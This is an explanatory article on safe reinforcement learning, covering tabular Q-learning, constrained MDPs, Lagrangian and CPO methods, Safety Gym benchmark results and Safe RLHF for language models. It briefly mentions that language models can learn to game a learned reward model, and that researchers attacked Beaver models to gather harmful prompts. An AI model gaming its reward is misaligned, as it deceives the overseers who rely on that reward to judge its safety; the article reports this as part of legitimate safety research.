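# Which safe reinforcement learning methods survived the move from tabular tasks to deep models

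## From tables to neural networks: what changed and what survival means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment.

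Researchers first developed many safe reinforcement learning methods on tasks so small that a computer could store a table with a separate number for every situation. Today's agents are neural networks that play video games, steer robots and write text, and they may encounter too many situations for any table to hold. Determining how much of the older work still applies takes both mathematics and experiments.

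### A grid with six squares

In a small example task, an agent moves around a grid of two rows and three columns. It starts at the bottom left, the goal is at the bottom right, and the square between them is a pit. Each action moves the agent one square up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, falling into the pit gives −10, and either one ends the run. Every other move gives 0.

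This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which models a task as states (here the squares), actions (the four moves), transition probabilities (where each move leads, here with certainty) and rewards. "Markov" means that, given the current state, the agent's earlier route has no effect on what happens next. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward of a run, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the safe route (up, right, right, down) has a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.29. The direct step to the right has a return of −10.

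Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Four squares where the run continues and four moves make sixteen entries. After each move the agent corrects one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the step size α is the fraction of that gap that each update closes. In this example, every entry starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent happens to take the safe route four times in a row.

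| After run | Start: up | Top left: right | Top middle: right | Top right: down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| In the limit | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The reward at the goal spreads back by one square per run. Stepping right from the start leads into the pit and lowers the entry for that move from 0 to −5, so an agent that always picks the highest entry will not repeat it. But moving down from the top middle square leads into the same pit, and the entry for that move is still 0. The agent may well have to fall in twice to learn about one pit. Even a grid of six squares therefore poses the problem of safe exploration, which means avoiding unacceptable errors during learning as well as after it.

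Tabular Q-learning is slow, but it provably reaches the optimal values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule. The proof rests on a property called contraction: a noise-free update of the whole table shrinks its largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Chen and Maguluri (2026) derive convergence rates from the same property in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*. With a fixed step size, the mean squared error falls geometrically to a floor proportional to the step size. If the step size starts large enough and shrinks like 1/k after k updates, the mean squared error falls toward zero like 1/k.

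### What the network changes

A 9×9 grid has 81 states, so a table covering four moves in each state has 324 entries. Adding ten on-off switches multiplies the number of states by 1,024, to 82,944. The Atari 2600, a 1977 games console, has 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory, according to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software researchers use to train agents on its games. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) explains that those bytes fully specify the state in one-player joystick games, so such a game has at most 2^1024 states, about 1.8 × 10^308. Play reaches only a small fraction of these states, but nobody can list in advance which ones. The number is even larger for text, where a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) allows about 10^470 sequences of just 100 tokens.

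Function approximation replaces the table with a formula whose adjustable weights turn a description of the state into estimated values. In deep reinforcement learning, that formula is a neural network. The standard example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned Atari games from the screen. One version studied in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) has 1.7 million weights, so each weight affects the estimated values of an enormous number of states. As a result, an agent that has encountered one pit may avoid others that look like it, but correcting the value of one state also shifts the values of others, whether or not they needed correcting.

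*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) works through an older example in which value estimates diverge with only two states and one weight. The first state has estimated value w and the second has 2w. All rewards are 0, so w = 0 would be exactly right. If we update only the first state, its target is the discounted value of the second, γ × 2w, and w changes in proportion to (2γ − 1)w. With γ = 0.9, a step size of 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, the target is 1.8, so the first update raises w to 1.08, which also raises the target. Every update multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates it is near 2,200. In a table with the same starting values of 1 and 2, the first entry would settle at 1.8, because the second would stay at 2.

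The "deadly triad" behind this failure is function approximation, bootstrapping (computing targets from the agent's own estimates) and off-policy learning (updating some states relatively more often than the policy being evaluated would visit them). DQN combines all three and still works. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 configurations of it on 57 Atari games, three times each. They clipped rewards so that no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning targets, 61% of runs produced values beyond that bound. Estimates often exceeded a million before coming back down, though no run diverged without limit. Computing the targets from an older, frozen copy of the network, known as a target network, made such episodes much rarer.

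They found that larger networks were less stable than smaller ones. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that a more flexible network can keep states apart and so behaves more like a table.

The policy changes as well as the values. Schaul and colleagues found that in a typical DQN run on Atari, a single update changes the preferred action in about 10% of states. When they had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median guess was 1,000. On Catch, a toy game small enough to solve exactly, they moved step by step from tabular methods to something close to DQN and found that function approximation was the factor most closely tied to the effect. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the same effect in terms of the network's outputs, which change for states outside the batch used for training.

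Much of this churn does not lower the score, and Schaul and colleagues argue that it even helps exploration. But an action that doesn't affect the score may still break a safety rule, so inspecting the policy before an update gives only weak evidence about its safety afterward.

The convergence proof for tabular methods does not carry over to neural networks. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "assuming tabular convergence transfers to neural networks" among the practical pitfalls. Theorists have recovered some guarantees. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2023) points out that Q-learning can diverge even with linear approximation, and proposes a stable variant that adds a target network and caps the estimates. *Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Q-Networks* (2025) has a convergence theorem for a deep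 version, but it requires, among other things, that the updates reduce the true error on average. Checking such conditions for deep networks "remains an open research challenge in general", so the theorem offers little assurance to someone deploying a particular network.

### A language model as a policy

A language model fits the MDP format surprisingly well. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) define the MDP token by token. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old text with that token added, so transitions are completely predictable. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cost is harder to define. The pit in the grid is easy to identify, but whether language is harmful depends on context in ways that are hard to specify in writing, so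 Chen and colleagues try to learn the constraints from labelled examples.

The same model is also a policy at two coarser levels, and a safety method that is impractical at one level may be practical at another. At the level of the whole answer, the state is the user's request, the action is the complete reply, and the run ends after one step. This suits human judges, who can rate a reply but would struggle to rate individual tokens. At the level of the tool call, the model works as an agent whose actions are commands such as running a program, sending an email or deleting a file. The state includes the results of earlier commands. Transitions become uncertain again because commands act on a world outside the text, but each command has a name and arguments that a simple program can check against a rule.

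Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually works with whole answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the common version, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers, so scores of 2 and 1 imply a preference of about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, typically with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. In the grid, the reward was part of the task's definition, but here it is a learned approximation, and Chen and colleagues warn that models can learn to game it instead of becoming safer.

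### Training, checking and the kind of limit

Some methods change what the agent learns. Constrained training adds costs and limits their total, and side-effect penalties subtract reward for needless changes to the surroundings. Other methods leave the policy unchanged and check the actions it proposes. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) describes shielding as a verified filter between the policy and the environment. Reachability analysis computes which states can lead to failure, and filters based on it override actions that would leave the safe region. A classifier trained on a human overseer's vetoes can also block actions. Statistical safe exploration limits the agent during learning to actions that are safe with high probability under a model of its uncertainty.

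A training method needs only a cost signal, but the agent generally has to incur some costs before it learns to avoid them. A runtime check can protect the agent from its first move onward, provided someone can work out beforehand which actions lead to harm, and it stays in place while updates change the policy. The two can also be combined. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, observes that constrained learning reduces unsafe proposals, so a runtime check needs to intervene less often.

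Methods also differ in what they guarantee. If a robot's cost is the number of times it bumps into something, and the limit is an average of 25 bumps per run, a policy with 25 bumps in every run meets the limit, but so does one with none in 99 runs and 2,500 in the hundredth. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to define the safety constraint. The most popular limits the expected total cost, as in this example. Stricter ones require the total to stay within the limit in every run, with probability 1, or the cost to stay within it at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque on a robot's joints as an example of where to use the strictest kind, because exceeding the maximum once can ruin the hardware.

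A limit on an average can still bound the risk in individual runs, because the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. If that expectation is at most 0.01, the probability is at most 1%. A limit of 25 gives no useful bound, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Plain RLHF also optimises an average, so a model can have a high expected score and still, on rare occasions, give a terrible answer.

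### Four tests of survival

A method can survive the move to neural networks in one sense and fail in another, so describing the outcome requires four tests.

1. Does it still run? It has to work with a neural-network policy on a task too large to list, at a tolerable cost in computing. If someone first has to build a small model of the task by hand, the method has passed only for tasks where such a model exists.
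2. Does its guarantee still hold? Either the conditions of the original theorem are true of the larger system, or a new theorem covers it. A low rate of violations in experiments is good news, but it is a measurement and not a guarantee.
3. Does it beat simple baselines? Obvious rivals are ordinary training with a fixed penalty for each violation and a short handwritten rule. The comparison has to cover reward and violations together, since an agent that never moves never falls into a pit.
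4. Does anyone use it in a deployed system? A benchmark result or a place in a software library does not count.

In practice, a method can pass one test of survival and fail another. For the expected-cost formulation, Wachi and colleagues list twelve methods that have no theoretical guarantee of safety during or after training, including constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian. For limits at every step with a fixed threshold, they list eight methods, seven of which have a guarantee both during and after training. Yet four shared code collections include CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, while the guaranteed methods are available only as their authors' own code, if they have public code at all.

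## Constrained MDPs in simulated control tasks

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each action has a reward and one or more separate safety costs, and each cost has a limit on its expected total. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those that stay within every limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for the theory.

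OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated robot tasks, argues for constrained MDPs using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With an ordinary reward, the designer sets the fine before training, and if trips pay well enough, the car may learn to crash often and accept the fines. In a constrained MDP, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate instead, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

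### An exact solution for small problems

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that linear programming finds an optimal policy for a finite CMDP with known transition probabilities. The linear program solves for x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit after t steps is weighted by γ^t. The return is the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the sum of x(s, a) c(s, a), so both are linear in x.

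Not every x is possible, because the agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. This gives one equation per state:

Σ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The left-hand sum is over actions a, and the right-hand sum is over every previous state s′ and action a′. μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that a′ leads from s′ to s. Given these equations, the cost limit and the requirement that no x is negative, a standard solver finds the optimum. Dividing x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in s gives the probability that the optimal policy takes a in s.

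For the 9×9 grid with four moves, the linear program has 324 unknowns, 81 equations and one inequality for the cost limit. If it has a solution, it has an optimal one with at most 82 positive unknowns. An agent that visits all 81 states therefore needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state.

The optimal policy in a constrained MDP may need to randomise, even when there is only one decision. Suppose a fast action has reward 10 and cost 1, a slow one has reward 4 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.25. If the agent takes the fast action with probability p, its expected return is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is p. The best choice is p = 0.25, which gives an expected return of 5.5. An agent that cannot randomise has to take the slow action and gets 4.

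### Why the multiplier oscillates

A program with an unknown for every state and action is hopeless for a video game or a robot with continuous joint angles. The usual replacement is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. It subtracts λ times the excess cost from the return, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier:

L(p, λ) = 4 + 6p − λ(p − 0.25)

At price λ the fast action is worth 10 − λ and the slow one 4. Below λ = 6 the agent should always go fast, and above 6 it should always go slow. At exactly 6, L is 5.5 whatever p is, so the agent is indifferent. The correct multiplier is 6, but nothing in the objective then leads the agent to p = 0.25. (The 6 also has a meaning of its own: loosening the limit by 0.01 would raise the best return by 0.06.)

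In practice nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it after each measurement of the policy's cost J_C against the limit d:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

Suppose that α is 1, λ starts at 0, and the agent always switches to the better action, going slow when the two tie. Its first eight policies are all fast, and each incurs four times the permitted cost. It then adopts one slow policy at λ = 6 before settling into a cycle.

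| Multiplier | Value of fast action | Choice | Cost | Change in multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.75 | 4.25 | fast | 1 | +0.75 |
| 6.50 | 3.50 | slow | 0 | −0.25 |
| 6.25 | 3.75 | slow | 0 | −0.25 |
| 6.00 | 4.00 | slow (tie) | 0 | −0.25 |

Over the whole cycle, the agent goes fast a quarter of the time and earns an average reward of 5.5, which is optimal. But none of the four policies is optimal by itself, and a developer who stops training at the wrong moment gets the policy that always goes fast.

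A neural network changes more gradually, so the policy oscillates smoothly instead of jumping. If p changes at the rate η(6 − λ) and λ at the rate α(p − 0.25), then p oscillates around 0.25 without settling. The multiplier rises for as long as the cost is above the limit. By the time the cost has fallen back to the limit, λ is well above 6, so the cost keeps falling. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes the same cycle in deep reinforcement learning. Once the policy meets the limit, the multiplier falls, reward dominates the updates, and the policy may drift back over the limit.

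### The Lagrangian method with neural networks

The method needs only small additions to an ordinary training algorithm. Two common choices are trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Both make actions more likely if they turned out better than the policy's average, and both restrain how far the policy can move in one update. The Lagrangian versions also estimate each action's effect on future cost. A training round then has three steps:

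1. Run the current policy and record rewards and costs.
2. Update the network to increase return minus λ times cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost was above the limit, and lower it if the cost was below.

Achiam and colleagues object that the policy is sure to meet the limit only once training has converged. They also found the result sensitive to α. If α is too small, the multiplier reacts too slowly to enforce the limit, and if it is too large, the multiplier overcorrects and the agent becomes too cautious.

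### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to stay close to the limit throughout training. Instead of letting a multiplier drift up and down, CPO computes a new one from scratch at every update:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost.
2. From the same data, estimate how small changes to the network's weights would affect return and cost.
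3. Find the change that raises the return most, subject to two conditions: the predicted cost stays within the limit, and the new policy stays close to the old one.
4. If no change satisfies both conditions, ignore the reward and take the step that lowers cost.
5. Shrink the step until the estimates from the data satisfy both conditions.

In the fast-and-slow example, the cost is linear in p, so CPO's cost prediction is exact. Starting from 0.1, p would rise to 0.25 and stay there.

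Larger tasks are harder because the data come from the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit others. That is why CPO limits the distance between the two, which it measures by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their action probabilities. If this is at most δ, Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, that results when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones.

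The theorem covers neural networks, but its bound is loose. The 2017 experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which makes the permitted excess about 5,629 times ε. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, so with a limit of 10, the bound rules out nothing unless ε is below about 0.034. Much of this looseness comes from the long horizon, since with γ = 0.9 the factor would be about 13. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update, not used in CPO, that would keep every policy within the limit, but its penalty for changing the policy is so steep for discount factors near 1 that the steps might be very small.

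The working algorithm departs from the theorem by treating return and cost as linear in the weights and the KL divergence as quadratic, and by estimating all of them from a finite sample. To leave a margin for error, Achiam and colleagues added a second network that predicts the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and counted this prediction as extra cost. These approximations explain why Wachi and colleagues list the method among those without a safety guarantee, despite its published bound.

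"Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its method, CPO, on simulated robots in two tasks. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower strip. In Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. Both tasks used a point mass and a four-legged "ant", and Circle also used a humanoid. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there in all five combinations of robot and task. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit eventually but exceeded it earlier in training. With the ant on Circle, its cost spiked after about 350 updates, when the robot learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could substantially reduce its return.

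In four of the five combinations, the costs in this comparison included predicted danger as well as real violations. In a separate test on the real costs, CPO came close to the limit even without the predictor.

### Safety Gym reverses the ranking

Two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested the same methods on harder tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Achiam had also worked on the earlier paper. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs with three controls each. The robots have to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. Each combination of robot and task has two constrained levels, the second more crowded with hazards, for a total of 18 environments.

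The obstacles include danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit is an average cost of 25 per run. The layout changes at random before every run, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and the Doggo robot for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment.

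Ray and colleagues expressed the results relative to PPO trained without constraints. A normalised return of 0.5 is half of PPO's return. A normalised violation of 0.5 means that the average cost exceeded the limit of 25 by half as much as PPO's did. If PPO had an average cost of 125, CPO's overall normalised violation of 0.593 would correspond to an average cost of about 84.

| Method (return / violation) | All 18 | Point | Car | Doggo |
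| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 / 1.132 | 1.436 / 0.975 | 1.158 / 0.909 | 0.688 / 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.784 / 0.593 | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.552 / 1.065 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 / 0.018 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.054 / 0.019 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 / 0.026 | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.0 / 0.021 |

The Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the cost limit, while CPO exceeded it in nearly every environment. On Doggo, CPO's average violation was slightly larger than PPO's, even though PPO had no information about costs. OpenAI's announcement described these findings as "overturning a previous result in the field."

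CPO earned much more reward, but it ranks lower because Ray and colleagues place any agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that meets it. That rule is right if the limit is a real requirement. If the limit of 25 is only a rough target, CPO made a different trade-off between reward and cost, and on the Point robot it matched PPO's return with about a third of PPO's excess cost.

Ray and colleagues attribute the reversal to approximation errors in CPO, and infer that their tasks are harder than those used to test it before. They also left out the network that predicts danger. That omission probably doesn't explain the whole change, because CPO did nearly as well without the network in 2017, though the tasks then were easier.

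The update rules may also explain why the same errors hurt the Lagrangian methods less. A multiplier that carries over between updates keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit, whatever the cause. CPO also measures the excess, but it relies on a new local prediction at each step of how much the update will reduce that excess. If CPO overestimates the reduction every time, nothing accumulates to correct the error.

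TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on Doggo, the legged robot, but TRPO-Lagrangian kept only 5% of PPO's return and PPO-Lagrangian kept none. Unconstrained training taught Doggo to walk, and constrained training taught the simpler robots to earn reward within the limit on several tasks, but the constrained methods struggled to teach Doggo to walk safely. Doggo's first clumsy movements may drive up the multiplier before it has learned to earn any reward, though Ray and colleagues did not test this. Crowding also reduced returns, with TRPO-Lagrangian's falling from 0.509 on the first level to 0.153 on the more crowded second level.

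The settings for each type of algorithm were tuned by hand, and the paper warns against treating the results as the best each could achieve. CPO and the Lagrangian methods differ widely in violations on all three robots, so tuning would need to have a large effect to close the gap. The difference between the two Lagrangian methods is less certain because the experiments used only three seeds.

Even complete success on this benchmark would involve a lot of unsafe behaviour. An agent that exactly met the limit on average throughout training would spend 250,000 of its 10 million steps in unsafe interactions. For Doggo, the figure would be 2.5 million steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods can do little to reduce this if they learn only from fresh experience.

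### Adding friction to the multiplier

Engineers have long dealt with oscillation in thermostats and cruise control by means of PID controllers, which react to the present error (the proportional term), the accumulated error (the integral term) and the rate of change (the derivative term). The ordinary multiplier update uses the accumulated error alone. In 2020 Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed using all three:

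λ = max(0, K_P (J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D D)

Here I is the running sum of past errors, which cannot go below zero, D is the latest rise in cost, and the K's are weights that the designer sets. In the fast-and-slow example, the proportional term means the multiplier can start to fall as soon as the cost does, even while the cost is still above the limit. The swings therefore die out, and p settles at 0.25.

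*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) reports similar results with neural networks. When the multiplier depended on the accumulated error alone, a high learning rate made it swing wildly and lowered the return. Adding a proportional term damped the swings in cost and return on one of Doggo's button tasks, and a derivative term could prevent the cost from overshooting. The thesis presents this small change as the direction its research took after Safety Gym exposed CPO's limits. Some of the Doggo tests had looser cost limits than the original benchmark, with 200 on that button task and 50 on one of the goal tasks. The tests show better control of the multiplier, but not that Doggo can do its tasks at a limit of 25.

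### Safety-Gymnasium

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark on newer software, added robots and tasks, and compared 16 algorithms in 54 environments. The new tasks include running under a speed limit, which was much easier than navigation. On the speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% compared with PPO but earned 45% less reward. CPO and the PID method finished within the cost limit on all six single-agent speed tasks.

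On the 20 navigation tasks in Ji and colleagues' main table, PPO-Lagrangian finished within the limit on 14, the PID method on 9, and CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on 8 each. CPO still did poorly, but so did TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the smallest violations in 2019. The PID method's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian was during training, when fewer of its episodes went far above the limit. CPO also fluctuated less than PPO-Lagrangian, as its designers had intended.

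Results for Doggo improved on some tasks. CPO achieved 30% of PPO's return on the first goal task at half the cost limit, and PPO-Lagrangian achieved 77% on a version of Circle at less than half the limit. On the button task, every constrained method that met the limit achieved 2% of PPO's return or less.

Ji and colleagues also compared their code with earlier versions of the same algorithms. On the humanoid speed task, CPO earned 71% of PPO's return in their version, 36% in another and 5% in OpenAI's, and it stayed within the limit in all three. They also divided average return by average cost across ten tasks. On this measure, CPO scored 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17 in the three versions, while CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian all scored between 0.51 and 0.64 in Ji and colleagues' code. The choice of code therefore mattered more than the choice among these three algorithms, which reflects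 a wider problem of unstable rankings in deep reinforcement learning.

### Methods of 2026

Researchers are still trying to stop the multiplier from oscillating. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write that methods of this family "often exhibit severe instability in practice". Their remedy starts from the augmented Lagrangian, a 1969 technique that adds a quadratic penalty around the limit. In the fast-and-slow example, applying this penalty to the average cost removes the agent's indifference at λ = 6 and gives the objective a single best point at p = 0.25.

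Cheng and colleagues apply the quadratic term to the estimated cost of each action, which in this example would shift the choice toward the slow action. They combine it with a diffusion policy, which builds each action by gradually removing noise and can represent several distinct good options. The combination met the cost limit on every simulated task they tried. Adding the quadratic term to a standard algorithm did not consistently improve results, so the success is due at least partly to the more flexible policy.

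Liu and colleagues keep the ordinary Lagrange multiplier and add a second way to make the policy safer. During training, their method tries small random changes to an action, uses a learned cost estimate to pick a safer one, and pulls the policy toward it. The weight on this pull never falls, so it returns at full strength if the policy goes back over the cost limit.

The experiments used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. Each method was built on two algorithms that reuse stored experience, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3. The plain Lagrangian method kept average cost within the limit on four tasks with SAC and five with TD3. Adding PID control raised each count by one. Both versions of the new method met the limit on all eight tasks, usually with competitive returns. The plain Lagrangian method's worst result was an average cost of 195, with SAC on the simulated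 cheetah.

Liu and colleagues also tested CPO, which exceeded the limit on six of the eight tasks. They caution that CPO, which learns only from fresh data, may need more training than this comparison allowed.

Costs also varied widely from run to run. When the new method controlled Point on the first goal task, its cost averaged 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7, so a run one standard deviation above the average has a cost of about 29, over the limit.

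### Constrained training on the four tests

The Lagrangian method of constrained training still runs with neural networks. It needs little more than a cost estimate and a multiplier, and researchers have added it to PPO, TRPO, SAC and TD3. Safe RLHF applies it to language models. Linear programming over visit frequencies did not carry over to deep models because it needs a list of states and known transition probabilities.

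The guarantees carried over much less well to deep models. In tabular tasks, linear programming finds a policy that meets the limit exactly. CPO's bound is valid for neural networks, but at the settings used in its own experiments it allows almost any cost, and the implemented algorithm only approximates the update that the theorem describes. The Lagrangian method guarantees a policy within the limit only at convergence, and in practice it may oscillate instead of converging.

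There is less evidence comparing these methods with simple baselines than one would expect after almost a decade of benchmarks. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50. For the ant on Circle, a penalty of 1 led to very high constraint costs, while with a penalty of 5 the agent never learned to earn any reward. This supports the case for automatic adjustment, but the study did not test values between 1 and 5, which a developer might well have tried next. Ray and colleagues had no fixed-penalty baseline in Safety Gym, and neither study tested a short handwritten rule, such as stopping when an obstacle is close.

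All these experiments took place in simulation, so they provide no evidence of deployment. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to complex real-world applications. Simulators also come with a cost signal already defined, whereas in most real uses somebody has to define it. Critics therefore argue that constrained training merely moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn costs from human judgements, as they do rewards. They also conjecture that a cost for hitting people would carry over from one job to another.

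Achiam argues in the thesis that Safety Gym can show whether a learning procedure works well, but is "not useful for evaluating the safety of a system" meant for the real world, because its hazards are crude. Even the best constrained algorithm could not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless someone had first assembled correct medical data and ways to measure the answers.

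## Constrained training of language models

Safe RLHF is a version of RLHF that limits how harmful a language model's answers may be on average. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents it as the first method to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. The method treats each complete answer as one action, assigns it a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm, and balances the two with the Lagrangian method.

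With no simulator to supply the cost, they have to build it out of human judgements.

### Separate labels for help and harm

Annotators read several answers to the same prompt. They first mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk of any of 14 kinds of harm, which include hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. They then rank the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a well-organised plan may rank first for helpfulness while a refusal ranks first for harmlessness.

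In ordinary RLHF, each annotator has to merge judgements of helpfulness and safety into one preference, and people weigh the two differently. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single preference, annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When they asked about the two separately, annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

### A cost model with a zero point

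The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a second network, the cost model, which gives each answer a score C.

Rankings alone are not enough to set a limit because they determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all predicted rankings unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore imagine an answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of 0. The predicted probability that a real answer is worse than this one is σ(C) = 1 / (1 + e^−C). A cost of 2 implies an 88% probability that the answer is harmful, and a cost of −1 implies 27%.

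If w is the more harmful answer in a pair and l the less harmful one, the training loss for that pair is

−ln σ(C_w − C_l) − ln σ(s_w C_w) − ln σ(s_l C_l)

where s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term teaches the network the ranking. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues start with the goal of maximising expected reward while keeping the cost C at or below zero for every answer the model might give to any prompt. They note that reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limit the average cost instead.

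Limiting the average cost is a much weaker requirement. Suppose a model gives 95 answers with a cost of −1 and 5 with a cost of +15. The average is (−95 + 75) / 100 = −0.2, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though 5% of its answers are very harmful.

The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The model in the example would fail the stricter limit. But if its 95 harmless answers scored −4 instead of −1, the average would fall to −3.05 and the model would pass, even though its five harmful answers would be as bad as before.

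Costs in Safety Gym are never negative, so a low enough limit on their average also bounds the probability of a violation. If costs can be negative, very harmless answers can offset harmful ones, and a limit on the average no longer bounds that probability.

Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cat-DPO* that a model can look safe on average while remaining relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories, and they propose a separate constraint for each category.

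### How the multiplier changes

During training, the language model writes answers, the two scoring networks rate them, and PPO updates the model to increase reward minus λ times cost. The objective is divided by 1 + λ, so at λ = 1 reward and cost have equal weight. The multiplier then follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ J

where J is a moving average of the cost minus the limit. In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. If the average cost is 5 above the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to about 1.05.

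Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes the relative change in λ proportional to λ itself. After a long stretch of safe answers, λ might be down to 0.1, and the same excess of 5 would then raise it by only 0.5%, compared with 5% when λ is 1. If the model became harmful again late in training, the penalty would recover slowly.

### The Beaver experiments

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, through three rounds of Safe RLHF, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round included new answers, new labels, new scoring networks and further training of the model. From the second round, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that drew out harmful answers.

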